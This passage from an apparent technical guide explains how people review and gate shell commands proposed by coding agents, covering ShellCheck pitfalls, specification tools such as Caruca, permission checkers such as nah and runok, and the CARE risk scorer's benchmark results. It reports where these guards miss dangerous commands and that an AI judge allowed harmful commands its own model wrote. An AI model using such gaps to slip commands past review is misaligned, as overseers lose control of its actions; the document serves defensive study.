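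A command's name can lead to the wrong manual page even on the right release. The `echo` page in explainshell's log documents the separate program of that name, which has the options `--help` and `--version`. Bash normally runs its own built-in `echo` instead, so typing `echo --version` prints the text `--version`. An explanation tool should therefore check Bash's built-ins before looking for programs.

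A harness could avoid most version problems by reading the manual pages on the machine where the command will run. However, coding agents often work in containers, which are isolated environments, and container images frequently leave out manual pages to save space. The harness could instead use the program's own help text, which also comes from the installed version. Linux Uprising's *How To Use grep To Search The --help Output To Find Out* (2021) uses `rm --help | grep -w -- -r` to pull out the lines about `-r`. The harness has to start the program to get this text, which is safe for `rm` because its `--help` only prints text, but unsafe for an unfamiliar script that may ignore `--help` and run as usual.

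### Programs without a page

The usual figure for explainshell's coverage is 29,761 manual pages, taken from Ubuntu's sections 1 (user commands) and 8 (system administration commands). The figure appears in Kamara's description of the site, which Laravel News' *explain shell* quotes. Neither copy dates the figure, but the description mentions the language-processing library behind the old classifier, so the count belongs to the original version of explainshell. The current README gives no new total, though it includes a command, `show stats`, that summarises the contents of any copy of the database.

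Relying on Ubuntu left gaps in explainshell's coverage. For example, Linux Commando's *learning command arguments using* (2015) pointed out that the site had nothing on `yum`, which installs software on Fedora and Red Hat systems. The project has since added manned.org, which ArchWiki's *Man page* describes as a collection of manual pages from various Linux distributions and BSD systems, with several versions of each package. This should make such gaps rarer, depending on which pages the project has imported.

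More manual pages will not help with code that exists only in one project. Coding agents often run commands such as `./deploy.sh staging`, `make clean` and `python3 import.py`. The script `deploy.sh` has no manual page. `make` has one, but `clean` names a set of instructions in the project's Makefile, and those instructions determine what `make` deletes. In *Kmdr*, sk found that explainshell did not explain Python commands. Even with a page for `python3`, explainshell could explain the interpreter's options but not what `import.py` does, so the reviewer would have to open the file to find out.

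## Warnings from ShellCheck and predictions from static analysis

The manual-page entries for `find $DIR -name '*.tmp' -delete` are the same whether or not `DIR` has a value, so they don't show the danger of an empty variable. ShellCheck, a free checker for shell scripts by Vidar Holen and other contributors, has rules for hazards of this kind. It uses static analysis, drawing conclusions about code without running it. ShellCheck's *README.md* lists three aims: to clarify beginners' syntax errors, to explain code that behaves counter-intuitively, and to point out pitfalls that could make a working script fail later. The last aim matters most to someone approving a command, because a clean-up line can work for months and then delete the wrong files the first time a variable is empty.

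### From a script to a numbered warning

According to its *DevGuide*, ShellCheck parses a script into a syntax tree, runs checks on the tree, and formats the results. Warnings from the parser are numbered in the 1000s and those from the tree checks in the 2000s. Each check looks for one pattern, such as an unquoted variable. ShellCheck's wiki has a page for each number, with an example of the problem, a corrected version, and an explanation. ShellCheck derives its warnings mechanically, as explainshell does its extracts.

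Some checks need to know what a variable contains, which the tree does not record. For these, ShellCheck uses data-flow analysis. Clang's *Data flow analysis*, part of the documentation for a C compiler, explains the method: the analyser treats the program as a graph of possible steps and passes facts along its edges until nothing changes. The conclusions then hold for every path through the program. ShellCheck's facts include the variables in scope and the exit codes at each point. Here it can use them to drop a warning:

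```
DIR=build
find $DIR -name '*.tmp' -delete
```

ShellCheck normally warns about an unquoted variable unless it can determine that the value has no spaces or special characters. Without the first line, it would warn about `$DIR`.

ShellCheck deliberately does not track assignments that depend on running the script, such as those made by `eval`, which runs a string as a command. Because ShellCheck began as a web service for checking untrusted scripts, it also doesn't open arbitrary files that a script loads with `source` unless the user allows it. If an agent's command starts with `source settings.sh`, the value of `DIR` may be set in a file that ShellCheck has not read.

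### Five warnings for a reviewer

If `report` contains `march sales.txt`, then `rm $report` tries to delete two files, `march` and `sales.txt`, because the variable is unquoted. ShellCheck's *SC2086* recommends double quotes but also describes exceptions. For example, a script may store `-j 5 -B` in a variable and rely on the shell to split it into separate arguments for `make`. Quoting the variable would break that script, so the warning can flag something the author intended.

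**A deletion path that may begin with an empty variable.** Quotation marks are no help here:

```
rm -rf "$BUILD/"*
```

If `BUILD` is empty, the path begins with `/`, and the command deletes everything it can in the system's root directory. The fix suggested in ShellCheck's warning *SC2115* is `"${BUILD:?}/"*`, which makes the command fail if the variable is unset or empty. The warning's example uses the variable name `STEAMROOT`, as in the Steam accident. A command substitution that fails and prints nothing can cause the same problem. An optional ShellCheck warning covers this case. In its example, a script should enter the `etc` directory of a separate system but enters the host's own `/etc` and overwrites the host's configuration.

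**An unchecked `cd`.** These two lines should delete some old reports:

```
cd old_reports
rm *.pdf
```

If a script has `cd old_reports` on one line and `rm *.pdf` on the next, and `old_reports` does not exist, `cd` fails, the shell continues, and `rm` deletes the PDF files in the directory where the script started. ShellCheck gives warning SC2164 for this and recommends `cd old_reports || exit`. It does not give the warning for `cd old_reports && rm *.pdf`, because `&&` already handles the failure. It also does not give the warning if `set -e` appears anywhere in the script. `set -e` makes the shell exit after many kinds of error, but according to ShellCheck's documentation, it won't necessarily prevent this problem.

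**Precedence in `find`.** A reader would probably expect this command to delete two kinds of backup file:

```
find . -name '*.bak' -o -name '*~' -delete
```

The `find` command deletes only the names that end in `~`, because the implied "and" before `-delete` binds more tightly than `-o` ("or"). Manual-page entries for the separate words can't show this, but ShellCheck has a rule for `find` that does.

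**Writing to the file that a command reads.** In `sed 's/Kim/Kimberly/' names.txt > names.txt`, the shell empties `names.txt` before `sed` reads it, so an author who wanted to change a name loses the whole list. ShellCheck also detects this pattern.

### The example with an empty variable

ShellCheck's advice depends on the shell, which a script usually names in its first line. The example command has no such line, so the harness would have to specify Bash. ShellCheck then gives one warning for the whole command, SC2086 at `$DIR`. Its message recommends double quotes to prevent wildcard expansion and word splitting. It does not mention deletion or an empty variable, and `ls $DIR` would produce the same message.

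The real danger is that GNU `find` will delete from the current directory if `DIR` is empty, and a reviewer would not learn this from the warning alone. The reviewer could read on the warning's ShellCheck page that an unquoted empty variable gives no argument, but only in a discussion of optional arguments. They would need the `find` manual to learn that `find` starts in the current directory by default.

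ShellCheck can warn about a variable that a script never assigns, but only if the name contains lowercase letters, because uppercase names by convention often come from outside the script. It therefore doesn't give this warning for `DIR`, where it would have suggested that the variable might be empty. If the author had written `$dir`, ShellCheck would have given two warnings instead of one.

The obvious repairs differ a lot when the variable is empty:

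| Starting point in the command | If `DIR` is empty | ShellCheck's warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `$DIR` | `find` searches the current directory | SC2086 |
| `"$DIR"` | `find` reports an error | none |
| `"$DIR/"` | `find` searches the whole file system from `/` | none |
| `"${DIR:?}"` | the shell reports an error and does not start `find` | none |

The third version is worse than the original, yet it gets no warning. SC2115 covers this mistake for `rm`, but ShellCheck has no equivalent for `find`. A tool for reviewers could display "If DIR is empty, this deletes from the current directory" when a `find` command contains `-delete` and its starting point is a bare variable. This message would still come from a fixed rule, and it would be much more informative than advice about quotation marks.

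### Destructive commands without a warning

ShellCheck reports likely mistakes. `rm -r photos` contains no mistake, so ShellCheck doesn't warn about it, even if the directory holds the only copy of someone's photographs. For the same reason, it doesn't warn about `find "${DIR:?}" -name '*.tmp' -delete`, which deletes every match under `$DIR`.

ShellCheck treats a few deletions, such as using `rm` on a system directory, as mistakes because they are so rarely intended. Narsipur, in a text hosted by Brown University, cites a script for an Nvidia graphics driver that deleted `/usr` because an unintended space split a path into two arguments, the first of which was `/usr`. But no general rule can distinguish an unwanted deletion of `photos` from a wanted one.

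An approval prompt should therefore not present "no warnings" as a sign that a command is safe. Comments in a script can also silence individual warnings. This is reasonable for people who maintain their own code, but when an agent wrote the script, the prompt should at least list the silenced warnings.

### Predicting effects

To predict what a command will change, an analyser needs a description of each program's behaviour. The usual form is a set of preconditions and postconditions. A precondition states what must be true before the command runs, and a postcondition states what is true afterwards. For `rm` with one path, and assuming that the user has permission to delete it, they look like this:

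| Command | Path is a file | Path is a directory | Path does not exist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `rm path` | deletes it | fails | fails |
| `rm -r path` | deletes it | deletes it and its contents | fails |
| `rm -f path` | deletes it | fails | succeeds, changes nothing |
| `rm -rf path` | deletes it | deletes it and its contents | succeeds, changes nothing |

The failures matter as much as the deletions, because they decide what the shell does after `&&` or `||`.

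An analyser can combine such descriptions with the shell's own rules through symbolic execution. It steps through the script with symbols in place of unknown values and splits the analysis into cases where the outcome depends on a symbol. For the example, with "matches" meaning names that end in `.tmp`, the main cases would be these:

| `DIR` contains | What `find` does | What happens to `list.txt` |
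| --- | --- | --- |
| nothing | deletes matches below the current directory | the shell empties it, `sort` refills it |
| one existing directory | deletes matches below that directory | the shell empties it, `sort` refills it |
| a path that does not exist | reports an error, deletes nothing | no change |

This is much closer to what a reviewer wants to know than ShellCheck's warning SC2086 is. Smoosh, the formal model of the shell, can predict what the shell itself does. Its symbolic mode simulates calls to the operating system instead of making them, and Greenberg and Blatt used it to build a tool that steps through a script. Predicting the deletion also requires a description of what `find` does.

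The number of cases doubles with each independent yes-or-no condition, so ten conditions give 1,024 cases. Analysers often avoid this growth by merging the cases into one summary that covers them all, called an over-approximation. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) defines a sound over-approximation as one that includes every effect the program can produce, though it may also include effects the program cannot. For the example, the merged summary might be "may delete `.tmp` files anywhere, may replace `list.txt`".

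A guarantee of this kind is valuable when the summary is short. If an analyser reports that a script can write only inside `build`, a reviewer can rely on that for every value of every variable. When a script contains something the analyser can't summarise, such as `eval` with unknown text, the analyser has to report that any effect is possible, which is correct but gives the reviewer no information. The guarantee also depends on the descriptions of the commands. If the description of `find` omitted `-delete`, the summary would not mention that the script can delete files this way.

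### ABash, CoLiS and Shseer

Three research tools apply these ideas to shell scripts. ABash analyses Bash by abstract interpretation, which runs a script on summaries of values instead of actual values. Felici and colleagues report that it found bugs in scripts from open-source projects. It does not guarantee a sound over-approximation, because much of the shell's behaviour depends on values known only at run time.

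CoLiS is a formally verified interpreter for a small core version of the shell language. According to Felici and colleagues, researchers have used it to find many bugs in Debian's installation and removal scripts. Morbig's three developers, who tested their parser on such scripts, also worked on the CoLiS project.

Shseer focuses on the file system, reasoning symbolically about a script's execution to find bugs such as the accidental deletion of a system directory. *Caruca* (Lamprou, Lazarek et al., 2025) reports that Shseer found the bug in each of 12 test scripts. Shseer's own developers wrote those scripts, so the result shows that the method works on the bugs they had in mind, but not how often it would miss bugs or report false ones in scripts written by others.

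Shseer needs a specification, meaning a full set of preconditions and postconditions, for every command in a script. CoLiS also depends on handwritten specifications. Writing them is slow, and different versions of a program can behave differently on Linux, macOS and BSD. Lamprou and colleagues give the example of a script that prepares a web library for download with `rm`, `cp`, `uglifyjs` and `gzip`. Shseer, ShellCheck and two tools that speed up scripts each lacked a description of at least one of these four commands.

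### How Caruca derives specifications

Caruca, published in October 2025, produces specifications by running commands many times and recording what they do. It needs a program and its documentation, but not the source code.

To find out how to call the program, Caruca first gives its manual page or `--help` text to a language model, GPT-4o by default, and asks for a structured list of options and arguments. The list gives each argument a type, such as path, integer or a choice from fixed values. Caruca checks that the result is well formed and tries up to three times. As with explainshell, the model is used only in advance, so it does not assess what a command does in the later steps.

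Caruca then generates test calls. Trying every combination of options is impossible for many programs, so Lamprou and colleagues checked how many options people use in practice, extracting about 665,000 command calls from more than 49,000 shell scripts on GitHub. Of these calls, 64.7% had no options, 29.0% had one and 5.9% had two. Only nine calls had more than four, so Caruca uses at most four options per call by default.

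The result of a call also depends on the files present, so Caruca runs each call in several environments. A path may lead to a file, an empty directory, a non-empty directory, or nothing. If the path is missing, its parent directory may be missing too, which affects `mkdir`. Files contain ordinary text, sums, JSON or images. For `rm` alone, this gives 8,749,056 combinations of call and environment.

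Caruca runs each combination in a sandbox that redirects all changes to a separate layer instead of the real files. It compares that layer with the original files to see what the command created, changed or removed, and also records the command's file-related requests to the operating system. It then uses the starting state as the precondition and the observed changes as the postcondition. If `rm -rf` removes a file, removes a directory and succeeds on a missing path, Caruca can combine these observations into the rule that nothing exists at the path afterwards and the exit status is zero.

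### Caruca's accuracy and coverage

Lamprou and colleagues compared Caruca's output with handwritten specifications for 60 commands and judged it correct for 59. The exception was `git`, which needs a directory with an existing repository, and Caruca doesn't create one. The specifications came from four tools:

| Tool | Purpose | Correct specifications or checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PaSh | runs parts of scripts in parallel | 52 of 52 |
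| POSH | moves work closer to the data | 16 of 17 |
| ShellCheck | warns about likely mistakes | 6 of 6 |
| Shseer | finds file-system bugs | 18 of 18 |

Only the last row directly tests predictions about which files a command changes. Most of the other rows describe properties that matter for speed, such as whether a program handles each line of its input independently. There is therefore much less evidence about effects than "59 of 60 commands" suggests. The number in the last row is also uncertain, because Lamprou and colleagues count 12 Shseer specifications elsewhere.

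The handwritten specifications contained errors too. PaSh treated `grep` as handling every line independently, but `grep -c` counts matching lines across the whole input. Repeated runs are a good way to find such errors, since a person writing a specification tends to think mainly of the common options.

Caruca's language model listed the options correctly for 116 of 120 commands, judged against lists that two graduate students spent 80 hours preparing. For `sort`, one of the other four, it omitted three options, including `-k`, which selects a sort key. Caruca would not have tested that option, so its specification would not cover `sort -u -k1,1 names.txt`.

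Coverage of real usage is harder to judge. Lamprou and colleagues report that Caruca's tests cover 97.78% of the command calls from GitHub, but only 10% are exact matches. The share rises to 18% if file paths of the same kind are treated as interchangeable, and integers likewise, which seems fair for most commands. It rises to 94% if all text arguments are also treated as interchangeable.

That last step works for `echo`, which only prints its text, but it fails for wrapper commands such as `xargs`, as Lamprou and colleagues acknowledge. When they allowed the step only for commands that print or filter text, the share was about 35%. The coverage a reviewer could rely on is somewhere between 35% and 98%.

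Running time is less of an obstacle, because one specification can serve many scripts. With up to four options per call, Caruca took an hour or less for 80 of the 120 commands, but 24 would take over a day, based partly on projections from incomplete runs. With a limit of two, every command would finish within a day except the image converter `convert`, which has a great many options that barely affect which files it reads and writes.

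### Caruca's results in ShellCheck and Shseer

ShellCheck can use only a small part of this output. Lamprou and colleagues counted 47 ShellCheck checks for particular commands. Of these, 22 reflect opinions about good practice, ten concern quoting, and nine concern shell built-ins, which Caruca cannot run as separate programs. Caruca generated the other six, and the researchers added them to ShellCheck's code by hand. The modified version passed all of ShellCheck's tests. Caruca also produced some new checks, including one that applies the system-directory warning to `rmdir`, which deletes empty directories.

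Shseer directly uses each command's specification, which describes the file-system conditions under which the command succeeds or fails and the changes that follow. When Caruca's specifications replaced handwritten ones, Shseer still found all 12 bugs in its test scripts. According to Lamprou and colleagues, Caruca now supplies Shseer's full set of specifications.

This approach would have trouble with the example command. Caruca's default tracing covers file activity, so a specification of `curl` would list the files it writes but not the server it contacts. Caruca also doesn't vary environment variables, which change how some programs behave. Its format treats options that share a position as unordered, which suits `mv -v -f` and most other commands, but order matters in `find`. If a specification put `-name` and `-delete` in the same position, it would not distinguish `find build -name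 '*.tmp' -delete` from the far more destructive version with `-delete` first.

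## Classifying commands as writes, deletions or network access

Most tools that guard a coding agent label a command's effects only by kind, such as "delete". An effect is a lasting or outward result of a command, such as a changed file or a network connection. A tool can assign these labels with a few lines of reference data for each program, whereas predicting which files `find` will delete takes a full specification of `find`. Reviewers can read the labels at a glance, and a harness can attach rules to them, such as asking a person before every deletion.

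### From the tree to a label

For each simple command in the syntax tree, the tool first removes any wrapper command. In `env LC_ALL=C sort -u names.txt`, the wrapper `env` only sets a variable and runs `sort`. safe-chains, an open-source command checker, strips `env`'s flags and assignments, then checks the rest as a command. If the inner command is a string, as with `bash -c`, the tool has to parse that string too. Wrappers can be nested, so tools limit the depth. *Wrapped Command Recursion*, in the documentation for runok, a permission tool for coding agents, sets the limit at ten levels and specifies an error beyond that.

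The tool then reads the program's name, its subcommand if it has one, and its flags, and looks up the combination in a table. It collects the targets of output redirections separately, because the shell opens those files whatever the program does. It converts all these paths to absolute paths, then uses the results to assign the simple command one or more effect classes.

The example command has no wrapper, and three nodes of its tree produce labels:

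| Node in the tree | Rule that applies | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| argument `-delete` of `find` | `find` with `-delete` removes what it matches | delete |
| command name `curl` | `curl` contacts a server | network |
| redirection `>` with target `list.txt` | the shell opens the target for writing | write |

`sort -u` only reads its input and prints the result, so the write label comes entirely from the redirection. A tool that checked only program names would detect the download but miss the write.

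Finally, the tool combines the results for the whole line by taking the most serious one. runok's *Compound Commands* describes this for verdicts, where deny outranks ask and ask outranks allow, so a single denied command blocks everything joined to it. Labels need a similar order. If delete ranks above write and write above network, the whole example is labelled "delete". That label is a sensible basis for a decision, since the shell may run all three commands, but it doesn't tell a reader about the download or the overwritten list. A tool should therefore keep the individual labels as well.

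Some effects arise only when commands are combined. For example, `curl -fsS https://example.org/install.sh | bash`, a common way to install software, runs whatever the server sends. Neither half reveals this on its own, because the first only downloads text and the second only starts a shell with no arguments. *How it Works*, in the documentation for nah, another permission tool, lists a separate "compose" step between classifying the parts and aggregating them.

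### Why the program's name is not enough

Many everyday programs have both harmless and consequential uses:

| Command | Effect |
| --- | --- |
| `find build -name '*.tmp'` | lists files |
| `find build -name '*.tmp' -delete` | deletes them |
| `git status` | reads the repository |
| `git push` | sends commits to another machine and changes the repository there |
| `sed 's/Kim/Kimberly/' names.txt` | prints a changed copy |
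| `sed -i 's/Kim/Kimberly/' names.txt` | overwrites `names.txt` |

The classification depends on a flag at the end of the line in the first pair, a subcommand in the second, and a single letter in the third. Tools usually handle such cases with separate rules for each program. For example, safe-chains treats `find` as safe unless one of seven flags appears. These include `-delete` and `-fprint`, which writes the search results to a file. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also treats `find` with `-delete` as a special case.

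nah takes this idea furthest. nah's *Action Types* lists 40 labels, with separate ones for creating files, deleting files, reading a Git repository, changing it locally, changing it on a remote machine, and discarding uncommitted work. It distinguishes ordinary outbound requests from requests that send data, so `curl` has two labels depending on its flags. nah's *custom taxonomy* warns that users can easily destroy this distinction. If someone adds a rule for the bare name `curl`, it overrides the built-in check of the flags, and `curl -X POST` then gets the same label as a plain download.

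nah's developers report that it asked a person about 4.2% of 101,194 Bash calls from a public record of Claude Code sessions, after they excluded one application specific to that dataset. This figure measures interruptions. It doesn't show how many of the labels were right, and a tool that labelled everything as harmless would score 0%.

### Resolving paths

A deletion in a build directory and a deletion in someone's home directory get the same label, so most tools also check which location a command affects, and they need absolute paths to do this. If the agent's shell is in `/home/kim/site`, then `list.txt` means `/home/kim/site/list.txt`, while both `../list.txt` and `~/list.txt` mean `/home/kim/list.txt`.

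*Core API*, part of the documentation for safecmd, describes how the package checks a path. It expands `~` and environment variables, makes the path absolute and resolves `..` components before comparing the result with the allowed directories, which by default are the current directory and `/tmp`. Resolving the path first lets the check accept `./reports/../list.txt`, which stays inside the current directory, and reject `./../list.txt`, which leaves it, although both begin with `./`.

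The current directory can change within a command line. For example, `cd reports && sort -u names.txt > ../list.txt` writes `list.txt` to the directory where the line started. A tool that resolves `../list.txt` against that starting directory would report a write one level higher and raise a false alarm. The same mistake can also hide a write outside the project, so a tool has to track `cd` from one command to the next or report the location as unknown.

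A path can also be a symbolic link, a name that points to a file elsewhere. The command text doesn't show this, so a tool has to check the file system. Variables are harder to resolve. A tool can look up `DIR` in its own environment, but the shell that runs the command may have a different value, especially if an earlier part of the line sets it. In the example, a tool should therefore report a write to `/home/kim/site/list.txt` and a deletion at an unknown location.

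### Two small tools, safecmd and runok

safecmd turns the labelling around and lists what it considers harmless. A line runs only if every simple command in it matches an entry and every output file is in an allowed directory. An entry matches whole words from the start of a command, so `git status` covers `git status --short` but not `git push`. It can also name forbidden flags, arguments that contain a further command, and arguments that name an output file. The entry for `find` forbids `-delete`, so safecmd rejects the example. Without that flag the line would pass. `list.txt` is in the current directory, and the entry for `curl` restricts where it may write, not which servers it may contact.

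The default list in *Core API* has no entry for `sed`, so safecmd refuses even `sed -n 1,20p names.txt`, which only prints twenty lines. The list does include `git checkout`, since it is meant to allow read-only and easily reverted commands. nah classifies `git checkout .` as discarding uncommitted changes and asks first. Both tools classify commands mechanically from tables, and they disagree because two people judged the same command differently when they wrote those tables. nah is right here, because Git keeps no copy of edits that were never staged or committed.

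safecmd's documentation says that the package does not protect against someone who is trying to bypass its checks, and that it provides no safety guarantees.

runok leaves the classification to its user, who writes patterns such as `git push *` and assigns each to allow, ask or deny. As described in runok's *Rule Evaluation Overview*, it splits the line with tree-sitter-bash, matches each simple command against all the rules, unwraps wrappers and repeats the match on the inner command, then keeps the strictest result. If no rule matches, it asks by default. A user with rules that allow `curl *` and `sort *`, and none for `find`, would get a question about the example. Patterns can mark words as optional, so `git [-C *] commit *` also covers the case in which an option and its value separate `git` from its subcommand.

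### CARE's four signals

safecmd and runok block a whole line if any command in it is forbidden. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that instead adds up several weaker indications. The checker allows a command, denies it, or gives it a provisional warning. It receives the text of the command, the project directory, the user's home directory and read-only information about symbolic links. It does not receive the user's request or the conversation, and it judges each command line separately.

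CARE first normalizes a command, using a fixed series of rewrites to bring different spellings into one form. It unwraps shells such as `bash -c`, simplifies quotation marks and escapes, and decodes some encoded text, without running anything. It keeps the original words next to the rewritten ones so that later steps can examine both. It then parses the result with bashlex. If parsing fails and the text contains a high-risk word, CARE denies the command. In a side test, bashlex failed to parse 11% of 65 dangerous commands.

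From the tree CARE computes four signals, each between 0 and 1:

| Signal | How CARE computes it | Some published values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| structure | the most severe construct in the tree | plain pipe 0.05; command substitution 0.30; pipe into an interpreter such as `bash` 1.00 |
| meaning | a base value for the program's class, raised by risky flags or targets | read-only 0; local write 0.15; unknown program 0.35; network 0.40; destructive 1.00 |
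| paths | the most sensitive path, depending on whether the program reads or writes | project directory or `/tmp` 0; reading in `/etc` 0.10; writing in `/etc` 0.70; private keys 0.85 either way |
| known patterns | the strongest matching rule, as its source's weight times its confidence | weights of 1.00, 0.85 and 0.60 for the three kinds of source |

The last signal uses 139 rules. Of these, 92 come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, and 31 from GTFOBins, a list of ordinary Unix programs that people can misuse to get around restrictions. Liu and colleagues wrote the other 16 themselves and gave them the lowest weight.

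### The score and the evidence trace

CARE combines the signals into one number, with weights *w* that add up to 1:

```
score = w1 × meaning + w2 × paths + w3 × patterns + w4 × structure
```

Below a lower threshold of 0.15 CARE allows the command, from 0.15 up to 0.35 it warns, and from 0.35 it denies.

Take the example command, with `build` as the value of `DIR`. Suppose that its meaning signal is 0.40, from `curl`, and its structure signal 0.05, from the pipe, and that the other two are 0. With invented weights of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, the score would be:

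```
0.5 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.205
```

That is a warning, but with the real weights of 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, the same signals give 0.125, so CARE would allow the command. Liu and colleagues call the score a heuristic rather than a probability. They chose the weights and thresholds on separate development data.

CARE's published table puts `find` in the read-only class, and its only listed refinement for `find` covers running a shell through `-exec`. Adding `-delete` therefore doesn't change the score unless one of the 139 rules or an unlisted adjustment covers it. CARE also isn't meant to detect every deletion. Liu and colleagues include among their safe examples a command that pipes the `.tmp` files under `/tmp` to `xargs rm`. An "allow" verdict from CARE therefore cannot replace a delete label.

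For each command, CARE stores an evidence trace, which contains the normalized text, the tree, the four signals and the provisional decision. Liu and colleagues print one for a developer who copies a build to another machine:

```
rsync -avz ./build/ admin@gpu01:/data/
```

The meaning signal is 0.40 because `rsync` uses the network, and the pattern signal is 0.75 because a rule for transfers between machines matches. The total is 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.345, just below the threshold for denial. A reader who disagrees with the result can see which rule caused it and change that rule.

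CARE consults a language model only for some warnings. CARE turns a warning into a denial without consulting the model if a strong catalogue rule matches, if the meaning signal is at least 0.70 in a high-risk class, or if the command writes to a protected path or touches secrets in any way. The model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, receives the remaining cases with the score and the names of the rules that matched. It answers "safe" or "dangerous" and is instructed to choose "dangerous" when unsure. It allowed the `rsync` command. When the model decides, the trace ends with its one-word answer, which a reader can't link to any rule.

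### How well CARE's verdicts hold up

Liu and colleagues tested CARE on 549 commands, having kept these and all close variants of them out of the development data. Of the 549, 220 were dangerous, mostly from collections that simulate attacks, and 329 were safe, mostly from a public set of commands paired with English descriptions. CARE flagged 167 of the dangerous commands and 3 of the safe ones.

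Of the 170 commands that CARE flagged, 167 were dangerous, so its precision, the share of flagged commands that are dangerous, is 98.2%. It flagged 167 of the 220 dangerous commands, so its recall, the share of dangerous commands that it flags, is 75.9%. F1 combines precision and recall as their harmonic mean, which is 85.64%. The false-positive rate, the share of safe commands that CARE flags, is 0.91%.

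| Method | F1 | Recall | False positives | Mean time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 22 text patterns | 29.46% | 17.27% | 0.00% | 0.01 ms |
| OpenClaw4Layer, a rule-based guard | 72.62% | 57.27% | 0.30% | 0.02 ms |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B judging every command | 73.09% | 67.27% | 11.25% | 45.90 ms |
| Granite Guardian, IBM's content-safety model | 65.58% | 82.27% | 45.90% | 17.25 ms |
| CARE without the model | 84.99% | 75.91% | 1.82% | 0.34 ms |
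| CARE | 85.64% | 75.91% | 0.91% | 2.32 ms |

The comparison is imperfect because Liu and colleagues reimplemented OpenClaw4Layer from its published description, and Granite Guardian was not built for shell commands. Still, the rules alone clearly outperform a general model that judges every command, and they take less than a hundredth of the time.

The model adds little on this test. CARE gave 117 warnings, settled 94 by rule and sent the other 23 to the model, which allowed three, all harmless `rsync` commands. The difference is too small to be statistically significant.

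Liu and colleagues removed one signal at a time from the version without the model. F1 fell by 26.7 points when they removed the meaning signal, 17.0 when they removed paths, 9.5 when they removed patterns and only 1.8 when they removed structure. Most of the information therefore comes from the table of programs and the resolved paths.

The results are most sensitive to the lower threshold. Reducing it from the default of 0.15 to 0.10 lets the rules catch 96.8% of the dangerous commands, but they also flag 23.1% of the safe ones. This is probably because, under the published values, an unknown program with no other indication scores 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105 and a plain download scores 0.12, so the default allows both and the stricter setting stops both. By default, CARE therefore allows a program that is missing from its table if nothing else looks suspicious, whereas nah labels it "unknown" and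 prompts the user.

Results were worse on commands from other sources. On three further collections of dangerous commands, each paired with an equal number of safe ones, CARE's F1 was between 66% and 89%, and it flagged 8% to 13% of the safe commands. On one collection, a set of published exploits, the 22 text patterns had a higher F1 than CARE (81.5% against 66.3%).

Another test, RedCode-gen, used 600 commands that Qwen3-Coder-30B wrote in response to harmful instructions. Liu and colleagues used an isolated container to run the commands that each guard allowed, and counted those that ran successfully as realised harm. This measure is rough, since a command can succeed without damaging anything.

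| Guard | Realised harm | Commands denied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 74.83% | 0% |
| CARE, rules only | 37.33% | 54.00% |
| CARE with the model | 52.50% | 38.67% |

The rules-only version of CARE, called the static enforcement profile, blocks commands that the rules warn about as well as those they deny. Using the model made things worse because it allowed commands that the rules had flagged. Liu and colleagues suspect it did so because the same model had written the commands. Even with rules alone, 224 of the 600 commands got past CARE and ran.

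### What the errors mean for a reviewer

CARE rarely flags a safe command, but it missed 53 of the 220 dangerous ones, almost a quarter. Its F1 score doesn't show this difference. CARE did better than average on deletions, catching 23 of 26 commands in the destructive group, but it caught only 50 of the 80 that reached outside the working area.

The test set is also 40% dangerous, a far higher share than among a coding agent's commands. Liu and colleagues work out the case in which 1% are dangerous. Of 10,000 commands, CARE would then catch about 76 dangerous ones, miss 24 and block about 90 safe ones. More than half of the blocks would be mistakes, so a reviewer may soon start approving blocked commands by habit. About one in 410 of the commands that CARE allowed would be dangerous, compared with one in 100 without any check. That is still too many to justify skipping a command that could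 do lasting damage. The real rates could well be worse, given the results on other collections.

These errors are less likely to mislead a reviewer who sees an effect label such as "delete" than one who sees only a verdict. If the prompt shows "delete" next to the word `-delete`, the reviewer can quickly check the label and decide whether the deletion is wanted. A missing label is harder to notice, but the tool can help by listing the programs it has no entry for, so the reviewer knows which parts of the line are unclassified.

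## How coding agents decide which commands need approval

A label such as "delete" describes what a command does, but the harness must still determine whether the command can run without approval. Its checker does this by reading the proposed command and returning allow, ask or deny. Users and administrators configure the checker with rules. The checkers in the major coding agents follow similar steps, but they differ in how they handle command lines they can only partly read and in how much "always allow" permits.

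### The common sequence

Suppose an agent proposes `git status && npm test`, and the user's only rule allows `git status`. A typical checker, like runok, parses the line, splits it into simple commands, compares each one with the rules and keeps the strictest result. `git status` matches the allow rule, but `npm test` matches no rule. If the default is to ask, the harness asks the user to approve the whole line. If the checker had compared the rule with the unsplit text, `npm test` would have run without approval, because the line begins with `git status`.

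Sometimes two rules match the same simple command, and here the agents disagree. Suppose that one rule asks about every `git` command and another allows `git status`:

| Agent | How it chooses between matching rules | Decision for `git status` |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Codex | the strictest decision | ask |
| Claude Code | deny first, then ask, then allow | ask |
| OpenCode | the last matching rule | allow, if the narrower rule comes last |
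| Gemini CLI | the priority number in each rule | depends on the numbers |

OpenCode's method makes exceptions easy to write, but a rule in the wrong place can cancel a stricter one above it. In Claude Code, rule order does not matter, but a user who denies all `aws` commands cannot make an exception for `aws s3 ls`.

These products change from month to month, so each description below has a date.

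### Codex

By default, Codex runs commands in a sandbox, a set of operating-system limits on the files and network a command can reach, whatever its text. Codex's rules control which commands may run outside the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, as of 3 June 2026, `allow` lets a matching command run outside the sandbox without requesting approval, `prompt` requests approval each time, and `forbidden` blocks the command.

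A rule lists the words with which a command must begin. OpenAI (2026) gives this one as an example from its own use of Codex:

```
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["gh", "pr", ["view", "list"]],
    decision = "allow",
)
```

It covers `gh pr view` and `gh pr list`, which display proposed code changes on GitHub. The inner brackets hold alternatives for one position.

Codex compares a rule's pattern with the command's list of arguments, not its raw text. The list for `git commit -m "Fix typo"` has four items, and the last is `Fix typo` without the quotation marks. Extra spaces between arguments therefore don't affect the match, but the order of the arguments does. The pattern `["gh", "pr", "view"]` does not match `gh pr --repo openai/codex view 7888`, because an option comes between `pr` and `view`. A rule can include examples of commands that should and should not match, which Codex checks when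 it loads the rule.

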